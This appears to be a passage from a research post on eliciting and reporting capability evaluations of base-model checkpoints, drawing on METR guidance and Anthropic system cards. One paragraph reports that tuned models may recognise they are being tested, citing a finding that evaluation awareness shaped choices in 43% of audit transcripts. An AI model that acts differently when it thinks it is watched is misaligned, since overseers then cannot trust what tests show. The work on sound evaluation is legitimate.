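A third participant agreed that the base model needed tuning, but argued that some abilities show best when the model continues a familiar kind of text. Chess games in training data, for example, are usually written in a standard notation, so a model may play better when continuing a game record than when a user asks it for a move in a chat.

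The format experiments support part of this argument, since a poor choice of notation hid most of what Qwen's base model could do. They don't show that a base model in its best format outperforms a tuned one. The evidence suggests that tuned models do better on agent tasks, though the argument may still hold for abilities that need only a single continuation. An evaluator with access to a tuned model's weights can test this directly by giving that model the same plain text to continue.

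Tuned models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, where a judge found internal signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Because the audits tested conduct, the figure doesn't show that the model hid any abilities.

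### Which version do evaluators and developers test?

In its March 2024 guidelines, METR tells evaluators to give a model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, and to provide the best available harness. If evaluators have several versions of the model or harness, METR tells them to use the one that performs best. The aim is to measure what the model could do with a plausible amount of further work. METR called the guidelines informed guesses that it had not tested in a full evaluation.

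An untuned base checkpoint doesn't meet these conditions, so its score can only supplement a test of a tuned version. METR's way of sorting failures is still useful for base models. "Spurious" failures have easy fixes that work on almost any task, while "real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. Common failures of base models fit these categories roughly as follows:

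| Failure | Category |
|---|---|
| The tool call is unreadable | Spurious |
| The model gets stuck on one unhelpful action | Spurious |
| The model submits unchecked work with plenty of its budget left | Spurious |
| The model persists with an unpromising search | Tradeoff |
| The model can't use information from earlier in the run | Real |
| The model misunderstands a technical problem | Real |

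For a spurious failure, METR allows the evaluator to fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the single mistake and continue, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success makes sense when a tuned model slips near the end of a task, but not when a base model breaks the format on its second step, because nobody knows how the rest of the run would have gone. With a base model, evaluators should correct the format and let the run continue.

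METR did something similar in a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o. Whenever the agent's next action showed a particular failure pattern, the researchers resampled until they got one that didn't. Four of ten previously failed runs then succeeded. Ten runs are too few to estimate the share precisely, but the result shows that correcting a single failure pattern can turn some failures into successes.

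METR also treats low success on easy tasks as a warning that the evaluator has not properly drawn out the model's abilities. A test for a base checkpoint should therefore include easy tasks. METR's example protocol (2024) includes tasks ranging from those that models of the time could complete to those that might indicate dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic says it generally evaluates multiple snapshots during training and bases its decision on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For Mythos 5.1, several scores on chemical and biological risks came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because of refusals. External evaluators may also receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. In describing the snapshots, Anthropic doesn't specify whether any came from before post-training.

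A jump in score between two base checkpoints may mean that the model has learned the test's format, and a jump at the start of post-training may mean that it has learned to use tools. Giving every checkpoint the same short tuning before testing would remove much of this ambiguity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a public risk report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, these reports must cover all publicly deployed models, as well as internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. They don't have to cover undeployed checkpoints, though Anthropic may include them voluntarily. The reports must include capability evaluations for each covered model, but the policy doesn't specify which version to test or how hard to try to draw out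 its abilities.

Developers who publish base scores may still run agent tests only on tuned models. *No Second Run* (2026) reports a 30-billion-parameter base model's results on 13 static benchmarks, including HumanEval, which gave a misleading ranking of the base models in NVIDIA's study. It reports results on SWE-bench Verified and CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in a separate comparison of post-trained models. The static scores are therefore the only direct measurements of the base checkpoint.

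### What a report should state

A base score is hard to interpret without the details of the test. A report on the hypothetical 7% checkpoint could provide them in a short summary like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

```
Checkpoint   two thirds through stage 2; no agent runs in its data
Tasks        100, including 20 easy ones; none public
Format       Markdown + XML; JSON scored lower on development tasks
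Prefix       3 steps by a named tuned model; checked for answers
Parser       first complete command; later text discarded
Limits       30 steps; 2,048 tokens per step; temperature 0.7
Hints        one after a repeated action; one after an empty submission
Runs         8 per task; server faults rerun
Result       pass@1 7%; pass@8 21%; pass@1 without prefix 4%
Failures     92 unreadable, 108 repeated actions,
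             262 out of steps, 282 wrong results
Tuned        same checkpoint; 70,000 examples from a named source;
             3 runs per task; no prefix; pass@1 19%
```

The four failure counts cover all 744 unsuccessful runs out of 800. The 92 unreadable runs and the 108 runs with repeated actions suggest that a better harness could raise the score. The 282 wrong results are more likely to reflect a lack of skill, although tuning might reduce those too. METR recommends reading every run that falls short of the best possible score and writing down why it failed. For 744 runs, an evaluator might first sort them with a model and then check a sample by hand.

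Evaluators should choose the format and fix the parser on separate development tasks. If they use the final test to choose the best of several formats, the score will be slightly too high. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model. For a base checkpoint, a good reference would be an open base model that other teams have tested before and after tuning. A very low score for that model would point to a fault in the harness.

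The report should name the model version beside every score. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, the summary of risk findings seems to attribute all the evaluations to the final snapshot, but a later passage attributes several of the scores to the helpful-only snapshot. A reader who saw only the summary could easily misjudge what a score measured.

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Its own brief test of the GPT-4 base model would not have met that standard. An evaluator who has done as little work on the prompt can still publish the score, but should call it a lower bound and state how long that work took.

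The tuned comparison needs equally careful reporting. For example, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* compares two models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, with each task run three to eight times. It also reports how much one model's scores varied between runs, about 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and 2 on DeepSWE, so readers can tell whether a difference is larger than the noise.

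An evaluator should tune at least one checkpoint. The gap between that checkpoint's scores before and after tuning may not apply to later checkpoints, particularly after a change in the training data. If a developer adds agent runs to the data in the third training stage, the evaluator should tune one checkpoint from before that change and another from after it.
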